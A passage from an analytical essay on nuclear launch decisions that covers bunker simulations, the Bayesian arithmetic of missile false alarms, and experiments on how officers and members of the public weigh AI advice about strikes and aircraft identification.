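Much of the gap probably comes from who seems to have struck first. Unlike the bunker simulation, Proud Prophet had senior players, time and plenty of discussion, but it still ended in general nuclear war once one side had used nuclear weapons. The officials whom Smetana and colleagues surveyed were also readier to advise a nuclear strike once an enemy had used nuclear weapons, although they were under no time pressure. People seem to find retaliation easier to justify than first use, even when it cannot save anyone already under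 attack.

The list of options probably matters too. Pauly's teams could talk through a crisis and propose their own moves, such as a message to the enemy or more conventional forces. A player in the bunker has to think of an alternative while three prepared strikes are on the desk. The list also affected answers in Weiner's survey, which had no siren. According to Scientific American, she wants briefers to present the choice not to launch with the same visual and audio support as the strikes. Slovic would add "pause and verify" to the options.

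The evidence that time pressure affects these decisions is weaker than the public debate suggests. Some participants may have launched to get the ordeal over with, but none of the published summaries compares a short countdown with a long one. Time pressure also works indirectly, because a short deadline rules out a long discussion. In team games, an official who proposes a nuclear strike has to defend it to colleagues, whereas in the bunker simulation the president has to explain himself if he wants to wait.

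The players' expertise may explain some of the difference, since Logan found that officers and strategists are less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons. The Biscuit study included policy professionals, but the public summaries do not show whether the professionals launched less often than the students.

### What a simulation can and cannot reproduce

A simulation can test whether people act on their judgement when they are distracted. Someone might say calmly that killing 5 million people on an uncertain warning would be wrong, then choose to do it in a virtual-reality simulation. A questionnaire alone would miss that difference. To measure it, researchers would have to record both the calm judgement and the simulated decision from the same people.

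People in the virtual bunker are probably under real stress, even though they know the missiles are not real, which is the usual objection to such simulations. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* describes a version with a computer-generated victim. Participants knew that she was artificial, but measurements of their skin and heart still showed stress. It was stronger in those who could see and hear her, and two of them emphasised the correct answers while reading aloud, trying to help her. People in the bunker, however, see and hear a siren, a clock and a general, and the Russians they might kill appear only as a range of numbers. The stress may therefore push them to act without making them care more about the victims.

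People's assurances that they would do the same in real life are weak evidence. *Using virtual reality to understand gun owner decision-making* describes ten people who faced simulated crimes such as shoplifting and armed robbery. Nine thought they would respond in much the same way in reality, though several complained that the characters could give only a few replies. The tenth said they would have tried to calm the situation by talking. The Biscuit also limits communication, since a player who tries to telephone Vladimir Putin learns that he is unavailable. That could easily happen in a real crisis, but it removes one of the few ways to find out whether the attack is real.

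Designers can influence the result through choices like this one. Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, helped design and pay for the Biscuit. Bruce Blair was one of its founders, and the scene in the bunker closely resembles his description of how the procedure hurries a president towards retaliation. Another team could build an equally detailed bunker from the account by Chambers and colleagues, with an adviser who says at the start that the submarines will survive and the president can wait. If most players in that version waited, the Biscuit's result would be evidence about the style of briefing more than about presidents.

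Running both versions would take many participants, but large simulations are possible. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons with 580 players. Other researchers have added AI advisers to simulated crises.

No simulation can make a player responsible for millions of real deaths or give them a president's experience in office. Carter's drills seem to be the only realistic practice any president has had, so inexperienced players in the headset may be fair substitutes for presidents in their lack of practice. Borger struggled to follow the briefing over the siren for several minutes before remembering that a president can order someone to turn it off.

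## Why judgement may change when a machine advises

In the Nuclear Biscuit, a voice reports "high confidence" that 299 missiles are on their way, and the player must decide how much to believe it. An AI adviser would probably express that confidence as a number. Whether the number would help depends on a calculation few people can do in their heads.

### How far to believe an alarm

Three quantities determine how far to believe an alarm. One is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds (p). The others are how often the sensor raises an alarm during a real attack (d) and how often it raises one when there is no attack (f). Bayes' rule combines them:

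chance that the attack is real = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, and the chance of a real attack at any check is 1 in 100,000. In ten million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being real, although the sensor is right in 99.9 per cent of its checks.

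Suppose a second sensor, equally good and working on a different principle, also raises an alarm. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019), which applies the formula to radar, explains that the result of one measurement becomes the starting chance for the next. The second sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 per cent.

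The second alarm is worth that much only if the two sensors have no common cause of error. If an AI system gives the second opinion by rereading the first sensor's data, whatever caused the sensor's error is still in the data. The system would confirm false alarms as readily as real ones, and the chance would stay at 1 per cent, though the agreement would look like confirmation on a screen. Even a small overlap in the causes of error makes the second alarm much weaker evidence, as the third row of the table shows.

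| Evidence | Chance of a real attack if it started at 1 in 100,000 | Chance if it started at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, repeated by an AI from the same data | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, where a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also fool the second | 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms from fully independent sensors | 91% | 99.99% |

The right-hand column shows a crisis, when an attack is more plausible to begin with. One alarm then raises the probability of an attack to 91 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-eleven chance that nobody has attacked. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the United States and Russia require two kinds of sensor to agree in calm times but may act on one in a crisis. It calls the stricter policy launch under attack and the looser one launch on warning. *The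 Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by Marsh, a US Navy officer, found accidental war "not very probable" under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

The calm column assumes too high a chance of attack, which makes alarms look more credible than they should. Barrett and colleagues list between 43 and 255 low-level missile alerts a year in the American system from 1977 to 1983. A sensor with the error rate above would produce 100 false alarms in 100,000 checks. If those 100 alarms came in a single year, which is within the recorded range, a 1 in 100,000 chance of attack per check would mean about one real attack a year. If real attacks came once a century instead, an alarm from two independent sensors would have only a 9 per cent chance of being real. Real systems should do better than this simple sensor against a mass attack, because hundreds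 of consistent tracks rarely appear by accident, but the starting chance of attack still matters a great deal.

Nobody can measure that starting chance. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* describes a dispute in which Podvig criticised attempts to derive a probability from past incidents, and Seth Baum, one of Barrett's co-authors, defended subjective estimates that people revise as evidence arrives. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* also treats probability as a degree of belief, and warns that thin evidence makes the figures "fuzzy". War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* suggests that an attacker might exploit a watch officer's belief that a surprise strike is unlikely, and wear the officer down with staged false alarms.

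People tend to leave out the starting chance altogether, according to *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026). Petrov did not, because he thought a surprise attack improbable before he looked at the screen. Software can make the same mistake less visibly. Engineers who train a classifier on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, and do not correct for this, in effect set the starting chance at one in two. One alarm from the sensor above would then indicate a 99.9 per cent chance of a launch, which is also the certainty of an attack that the Thule computer reported when the moon rose.

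### The two arguments side by side

Almost everyone in this debate wants a person to make the launch decision, but they disagree about how a decision aid would affect that person's judgement.

| | Case for decision aids | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software can filter out false alarms | Nobody has data on a real nuclear attack to train it on |
| Checking | Software can combine more evidence than an officer can | The officer cannot check its reasoning |
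| Time | Faster analysis leaves longer to think | Checking the machine, or acting faster, uses up the minutes saved |
| Consequences | A president could see far more than a one-minute briefing conveys | Simulated futures look more certain than they are |
| Responsibility | A person still approves every launch | Each person can leave the judgement to the machine or to somebody else |

### Training without a nuclear war

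Engineering work gives some support to the case for better filtering. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a flash with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, or spot readings that suggest a broken sensor.

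Such software can help even when it uses only one sensor's data, provided it uses details the original alarm ignored. Suppose it cuts the false alarms in the worked example from 1 in 1,000 checks to 1 in 100,000, but misses five attacks in a hundred instead of one. In calm times, an alarm would then have about an even chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. The extra missed attacks still matter. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes managing the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as the key to any warning problem.

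Software can learn from missile tests what a launch looks like, but nobody has a record of launches that turned out to be nuclear attacks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to use simulated attacks for training, which raises the risk of a flaw that nobody notices. The usual objection, that these systems cannot train on real attacks, is therefore much weaker for detecting launches than for recognising attacks. A perfect launch detector would have correctly reported the Norwegian rocket of 1995 without telling anyone whether Russia was under attack.

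Years of peacetime operation can show how often a system raises false alarms, but only tests and simulations can suggest how often it would catch an attack. The false alarm rate measured in peacetime may not hold in a crisis. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) regards the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear command. If jamming, deception and unusual military movements made false alarms ten times as common in a crisis, the 91 per cent in the table would fall to 50.

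Defenders of AI can fairly answer that warning officers have never seen a nuclear attack either and also train on simulations, so inexperience is not a reason to rule out only the machine. But Petrov drew on a general idea of how wars start, which he had not learned from sensor data. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI often lacks the understanding of context that Petrov used. Their argument applies best to software that receives only sensor data. A system that also read intelligence reports and news would have some context. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, judged in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the language models of that year were still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for nuclear intelligence work. That judgement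 needs rechecking with each generation of models.

Horowitz offers the broader reassurance that militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly and do not like giving up control of their most destructive weapons. NORAD also wanted its system to work, but its staff let a simulated war reach the live screens while testing new software.

### What an officer can check

Machine learning systems are hard to trace, and Lin adds that they find correlations but cannot on their own explain what caused a result. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) describe the practical difficulty in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. Tests can show that a system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but an officer needs to know whether a particular alarm is one of the exceptions.

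The strongest reply is that people are opaque too. Petrov said his decision was largely a guess, and a president on the telephone cannot inspect the reasoning of the warning teams. We trust many instruments we don't understand, as long as someone has tested them in conditions like those we use them in. Such testing is hard for nuclear warning, for the reasons already given.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that explanations may matter less than this argument implies. NORAD's officers rejected the computer's report before anyone knew why it was wrong, because they could check it against the sensors. Someone who has only the machine's fluent explanation has no independent evidence. In Lin's extreme case, that person is the national leader, who receives a confident recommendation from a system that is fully automated from the sensors onward.

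Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems, built with different algorithms and trained on different data, to agree before anyone relies on them. This would protect against a flaw in one model. But if both models received the same feed, it would not prevent false alarms caused by sunlight on clouds or test data on a live line, so two algorithms cannot replace two kinds of sensor.

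A system that combines everything into one picture could also remove clues that people have relied on. In June 1980 the officers grew suspicious partly because different command posts were seeing different attacks. Software that reconciled the screens would have given them a more coherent story. McDermott describes a bias called the illusion of validity, in which a coherent story makes people more confident but no more accurate. Designers can avoid this by displaying disagreements between sources. The wording of a report also matters, as in an example from Depp and Scharre, where software that detects the fuelling of a missile could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". Only "fueling" describes what the software detected, and it prompts an analyst to look for more evidence.

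Shanahan worries most about AI outside the warning system, in intelligence analysis, surveillance and ordinary planning, where leaders may not know that it has shaped what they are reading. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many other networks feed into them. In the worked example, if a flawed intelligence model persuaded officials that war was close, and so raised their starting estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the same false alarm would seem 91 per cent likely to be real instead of 1 per cent. Two reports that seem independent might also have passed through the same model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study these hidden influences now, because there might be no time to ask about them in a crisis.

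### Where the saved minutes would go

Horowitz and Messmer both think AI could give leaders more time. Horowitz uses Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower, deliberate thinking, and suggests that quicker detection would leave more time for deliberate thinking.

On Blair's schedule, perfect software could save about three minutes between the satellites' first detection and the warning officers' report, which would lengthen the president's six or seven minutes by nearly half. But software cannot make the missiles reach the ground radars any sooner. Reaching the president and advisers takes about five more minutes, and better telephones would probably shorten that more than better pattern recognition. The saved minutes would also come before the radars had reported, when the president would have an alarm from only one kind of sensor. That time would still be useful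 for waking advisers and asking questions, but not for deciding.

Amoroso and colleagues call the hoped-for gain an "illusion of buying time". Because a single false alarm could start a war, people would have to verify what the machine reports, and verifying an opaque system may take as long as the system saved. Officers could verify the alarm while others telephone the president, but they already verify alarms today. If they kept doing so just as thoroughly, the machine would save little time, and if they did less, they would be cutting back the checking that ended earlier false alarms. AI saves time safely only where its own check is good enough to replace a human one.

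Critics also fear that faster analysis will lead to faster action. This fear is more convincing for a conventional war than for a missile attack, where it seems overstated because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline and a president with minutes left does not have to launch early. Horowitz suggests that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war at machine speed might adopt launch on warning or authorize subordinates in advance to launch. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they trust their forces to survive a first strike. Lin similarly argues that the danger depends on a country's forces, since a state without vulnerable silo missiles has no need to launch them on a warning. The governments that most want the extra minutes from faster analysis are therefore likely to be under the most pressure to misuse them.

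### Showing the consequences

The one-minute briefing leaves out a great deal, and software could help most by supplying it. It could show deaths in both countries, include the effects of fire and famine with a range of estimates, and compare the result of waiting with the result of each strike. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining under extreme uncertainty.

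This kind of work does well on Lin's tests for a lower-risk use of AI, as long as it happens before a crisis. He asks whether mistakes would do little harm, whether commercial firms already do something similar, whether people have time to review the output, whether there is a known right answer, whether the rest of the system can run without the AI, and whether someone could limit the damage if it failed. Experts could spend months reviewing a casualty estimate prepared in peacetime, and a briefer could do without it. People would not have enough time to review an AI assessment of incoming missiles, and the harm from a wrong one might be impossible to undo.

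A machine's advice about the consequences of nuclear use is hard to check because there is no known right answer. Researchers disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce, so any single famine figure on a president's screen would depend on a choice among their estimates that the president would not see. Forecasts of how an enemy would respond are even harder to check. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, Johnson calls AI-generated enemy intentions and imagined futures "synthetic foresight", and contrasts them with wargames and similar methods, which make people work through the uncertainty themselves. McDermott cites an experiment by Scott Plous in which people rated a nuclear war that followed a particular conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO as more likely than nuclear war from any cause. This is logically impossible, and a machine that produces detailed scenarios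 on demand could encourage the same error.

Showing ranges and rival models side by side would deal with much of this. A fuller picture may still not change the decision. Brzezinski, for example, imagined the dead vividly and still wanted to retaliate. But an incomplete picture has no advantage over a fuller one that shows its uncertainty, so providing that fuller picture seems to be the strongest part of the case for AI.

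### Who made the judgement

According to Amoroso and colleagues, an operator who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine. These incentives make following the machine the safer career choice, even for an officer with doubts.

"Salvific User Error", Nathan Orlando's 2026 article in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, examines the crucial role of human judgement in averting nuclear use. The title fits Petrov well, because his report contradicted the computer's and might have looked like the error that night. The crew of the Vincennes also overruled a machine, with terrible results. It therefore matters whether officers can tell when to overrule a machine, and whether their superiors will tolerate an honest mistake.

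Defenders of decision aids can fairly say that responsibility is already blurred. Lawyers approve strike plans years ahead, warning officers judge only whether an attack is real, and launch crews check codes. Moving some of the judgement to engineers, who have years to think, might even improve it. But an engineer can set an alarm's sensitivity without deciding whether a particular warning justifies killing millions of people. Lin thinks wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in that decision, and that people who are not truly horrified by nuclear war are probably not the best ones to make it. Governments have promised to keep humans in control, but he notes that it is unclear whether their promises cover assessing warnings and recommending targets as well as the launch itself.

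### What would have to be true

The United States still has time to settle these matters. Depp and Scharre return to their earlier argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

To keep using their own judgement after an AI adviser was introduced, the NORAD officers would need at least one line to a sensor whose data had not passed through the adviser's software, and they would have to know which line that was. The system would have to report what the sensors detected separately from any assumption about how likely war is, so that an officer could estimate that likelihood from a wider view of events, as Petrov did. Engineers would have to measure the system's false alarms under jamming and deception as well as on quiet days. Officers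 who overrode it in good faith would have to be treated no worse than those who followed it. Engineers could meet the requirements about data lines and reporting with ordinary care. Officers' incentives are harder to change, and nobody can fully test a system for a crisis that has not happened.

The evidence gives less reason to want presidents' judgement carried over unchanged. Most players in the virtual bunker launched, and survey participants' answers changed with which strike they saw first. To improve on that, a useful aid would have to list waiting as an option and show all the options together. It would also have to work for very different people. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that a flexible leader who thinks in probabilities and one bound to a doctrine will differ in whether they trust, question or override the same advice.

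Most importantly, people would have to follow the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Horowitz expects people to trust a technology too much while it is new and exciting, then too little after it disappoints them, before their trust settles near the level the technology warrants. We cannot tell from theory how far people's trust would be from that level at a given moment, but we can measure it in experiments.

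## Experiments in which people receive AI advice

Tao Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an experiment from his undergraduate thesis that put 113 participants in roughly Petrov's position. They controlled American nuclear weapons in a series of imaginary crises with North Korea. In the last crisis, an AI warned that an attack was likely, although the evidence participants could read for themselves looked reassuring.

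### An AI that had always been right

Participants read five scenarios and had a minute and forty-five seconds for each. Every scenario listed 25 early-warning indicators, some more alarming than others. Participants estimated the chance that North Korea was about to launch and then chose whether to strike first. After each of the first four scenarios, Burga told them whether North Korea had launched, so they could see how accurate their estimates were.

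Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same 25 indicators. These participants believed that it came from a language model trained on military data, but Burga controlled its content. The AI was reliable in all four practice scenarios for one group, but for the other it failed once, reporting an absurdly high risk in a quiet scenario. In the fifth scenario, both groups saw an assessment that put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

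| Group | Ordered a strike in the fifth scenario |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% |

Burga interprets the gap as automation bias, or relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The AI seems to have worked mainly by changing what people believed. Participants' own risk estimates correctly predicted whether they would strike in 89 per cent of cases, and people tended to strike once they thought an attack was about 61 per cent likely. The AI's figure was just above that level, so anyone who adopted it would usually have launched without changing their view of when a nuclear strike is justified. However, the AI also recommended the strike outright, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the number and the recommendation.

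Four correct assessments are weak grounds for trusting a machine with this decision. An adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time would get four in a row about two times in three, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time would do so 96 per cent of the time, so four correct answers hardly distinguish them. The AI also had only the indicators that participants could see, so it could help only by interpreting them better. Amateurs might reasonably have expected it to do that.

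The result rests on few people. The percentages fit 3 strikes among 34 people, 4 among 44 and 11 among 35. About two-thirds of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and only one scenario tested whether they would follow bad advice. More fundamentally, Burga points out that no group received the same assessment from a human expert. Participants might have followed a colonel who gave them the 67 per cent figure just as readily. If so, the experiment is evidence of deference to advisers in general rather than automation bias.

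Burga gives reasons why the effect could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Officials might think harder when real lives depend on the answer, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under more stress, and a real system might analyse thousands of indicators that nobody could read in the time available. Officials might also have used the system for years. Long experience of a reliable system would probably matter most, since just four good rounds had a large effect here. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of research on automation bias supports this: people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

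### Telling friend from enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a much simpler task on far more people, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds, gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from a "team member", and could then change their answer.

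The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. They did so most often when the adviser was an extensively tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human.

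People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

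These rates measure reliance, not bias, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice was wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Among people with low practice scores, AI background seemed to improve judgement. Of the changes that affected whether an answer was right, about half were improvements among those with the least background, and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

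Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers about half as often. They changed 8.5 per cent of answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the comparison group changed between 11 and 12 per cent in both cases. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to either group.

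Kahn and colleagues then looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Their statistical model, which adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and familiarity with AI, predicts that when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Cadets got 77 per cent correct in practice and the public 52 per cent, but on these estimates that difference doesn't explain the gap.

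Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets all came from one country and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They answered three years after the public sample, by which time far more people had used chatbots. Because about half the advice was wrong, a habit of sticking to one's first answer would also have looked like good judgement. The cadets' response to descriptions of how well the advisers had been tested suggests that they were not only sticking to their first answers. However, the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, so the experiment did not reward this sensible response.

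The study's figure for algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been better) is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so this would mean that people rejected its advice nearly every time it was right. The count must therefore include many people whose first answer was already right and needed no change. The experiment is good evidence that the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but it provides little evidence of how often either group refused good advice.

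### When the advice is to kill someone

Neither aircraft experiment asked participants to shoot anything down. In Israel, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler studied a decision with more direct consequences, whether to approve an air or artillery strike that might also kill civilians. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they ask whether officers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or rely on human analysts because AI has limitations and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for its errors.

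*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting system that a military had used. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was larger when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

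More detailed information removed the gap. According to the paper's abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, this "explainable AI" encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the machine's recommendations. A reader who commented on Schneier's post says the added information was three pieces of source data for each target. If so, participants could judge some of the evidence behind the recommendation themselves.

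It is less clear that people made better decisions as a result. An approval rate can show that participants treated two sources differently, but not which strikes they should have approved. Someone who refuses an AI's recommendation to bomb a building full of civilians may be biased against machines, or may have correctly judged that the strike was wrong. It is also unclear whether the remedy, detailed information, helped people recognise good recommendations or just made them more comfortable with all of them. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful.

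Participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy also approved more strikes, according to the same reader's summary. Sagan and Valentino found something similar when they asked Americans about a nuclear attack on Iran. There is no obvious reason why more accurate information from a machine would remove this difference between people.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia decide whether to shoot people in filmed scenes. Each participant played a gunner with a remote weapon, protecting colleagues in an area where both civilians and enemy fighters carried arms. They were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds each and clicked the mouse to shoot. Some clips had on-screen labels that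 imitated object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one set of clips this is unsurprising because participants nearly always chose correctly without help. In the other set, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera, and participants did badly when it was a camera. The published estimates imply that they chose correctly only about three times in ten in the clearer footage, so most of them shot somebody who posed no threat. Correct labels could have improved many of these choices but had no measurable effect. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

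Dobos and colleagues suggest two explanations. They had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led participants to ignore every label. People also tend to trust what they can see for themselves over what an unfamiliar tool reports. Both explanations fit the result. Trainers could quickly change how they introduce a system, but better labels would not help much if people simply prefer to trust their own eyes.

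### Why the results differ

| Study | Who decided | What the AI advised | Compared with | Effect of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burga | 113 people, mostly non-experts | An attack is likely, so strike first | No adviser | More strikes, unless the AI had already failed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | The aircraft is friendly or hostile | A human analyst | More influence than a human still in testing, less than a well-tested one |
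| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | The aircraft is friendly or hostile | A human analyst | Similar to a human's; cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Strike this target | Human intelligence officers | Fewer approvals, unless the AI supplied details |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | This object is a rifle, camera, phone or gun | No label | No detectable difference |

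Burga's result and the Israeli result could both be correct, though they seem to contradict each other, because the experiments made different comparisons. Burga compared people who had an AI adviser with people who had no adviser, while the Israeli team compared an AI adviser with a human one. AI advice could easily influence people, but less than an intelligence officer's advice would. If so, the danger of using an AI depends on whether it replaces a human adviser. Adding a machine where there was no expert would increase the influence of bad advice, whereas replacing a trusted human analyst with an equally fallible machine might reduce it.

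How much people rely on AI advice also depends heavily on whether they can judge the matter for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, and they ignored the labels. The aircraft task was harder, and the people who did worst during practice relied on the AI most. Burga's participants had to turn 25 indicators into a probability of nuclear attack, which they had presumably never done before, and nearly a third of those with a reliable AI went along with it. If this pattern holds, warning officers who can look at satellite data are likely to be fairly resistant to a bad recommendation, while a president on the telephone, with no data to look at, is likely to be much less resistant.

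Shereshevsky notes that much research finds people reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The Israeli study supports this, because reluctance grew with the expected civilian harm. The stakes in Burga's experiment were higher still, yet people followed the AI, perhaps because refusing could have worse consequences. An officer who rejects a proposed target usually gives up one military advantage, but a president who rejects a warning of nuclear attack may lose the missile force or a city. Accepting and rejecting the warning both look terrible, so high stakes no longer favour caution.

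*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a European Leadership Network workshop where officials and experts described a fear of failing to respond to a real attack that outweighs the fear of responding to a false alarm. They thought a leader might act "just in case" to avoid being remembered for hesitating. An AI that recommended a strike during a missile warning would add to the pressure this fear already creates. None of the five experiments in the table tested the opposite case, in which the person wants to strike and the machine advises waiting. The aircraft experiments included both "friendly" and "hostile" recommendations, but the researchers did not report whether people followed one kind more readily.

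The workshop also suggests that people's trust in a machine depends partly on whether they agree with its answer. Groups of strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. When the AI's output matched what a group already expected, the group took it as confirmation. When it didn't, they were more likely to set it aside than to investigate. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. People who felt unsure of themselves might rely on the AI more heavily. These reactions would explain how the same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion on the same day.

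It also fits the Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct identification that contradicted what they feared. But the workshop report is based on what participants said in discussion and has no counts of how often anyone followed the AI. Some of the comments are about what participants imagined real leaders would do. The report is therefore more useful for forming hypotheses than for testing them.

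If the hypothesis is right, an AI adviser would be least useful when a leader has already made up their mind. A false alarm during a crisis would match the leader's fears, so the leader would accept the AI's agreement that the attack was real but be more resistant to a correct warning that the alarm was probably false. A similar problem could arise before any missile is in the air. Participants worried that an AI's low estimate of the risk of war might tempt leaders to take chances they would otherwise avoid.

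The experiments also differed in the feedback they gave. Burga's participants learned the true outcome after each practice scenario, so they could judge the AI from experience. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers gave feedback only on the practice rounds, before any adviser appeared, so participants could judge the adviser only from a sentence about testing. Operators of a nuclear warning system would be somewhere in between, with plenty of feedback on false alarms and none on attacks.

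Almost everyone in these studies also decided alone, with no superior and no standing orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could cause the same errors through procedures that require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn give an example from 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The automated systems for tracking and identifying aircraft had failed, and established practice was to leave the automated settings in control. A test of individual judgement would not have revealed this problem, because the organisation had already decided how much its crews would trust the machine.

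### What improves people's use of the advice

Seeing the AI fail had the largest measured effect. In Burga's experiment, one obvious mistake by the AI during practice reduced strikes to almost exactly the level of the group with no AI. Burga recommends training nuclear operators on simulated failures of many kinds. This training would be inexpensive and he has some evidence for it, but he tested only a case in which the AI's advice looked wrong and ignoring it was the best response. Participants who had learned to ignore the AI might also have ignored a correct warning.

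Other research gives reason to worry about this. Dobos and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose title says that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Both findings are about people losing trust in a machine after seeing it fail, and whether that reaction is healthy depends on how reliable the machine is. Burga's failing AI was wrong in one practice round out of four, so a person who then distrusted it was drawing a fair conclusion. If a system were right 99 times in a hundred, the same staged failure would mislead operators about its reliability. Trainers could avoid that by telling operators how often the system fails and under what conditions, and by including cases in which the operator is wrong and the machine is right.

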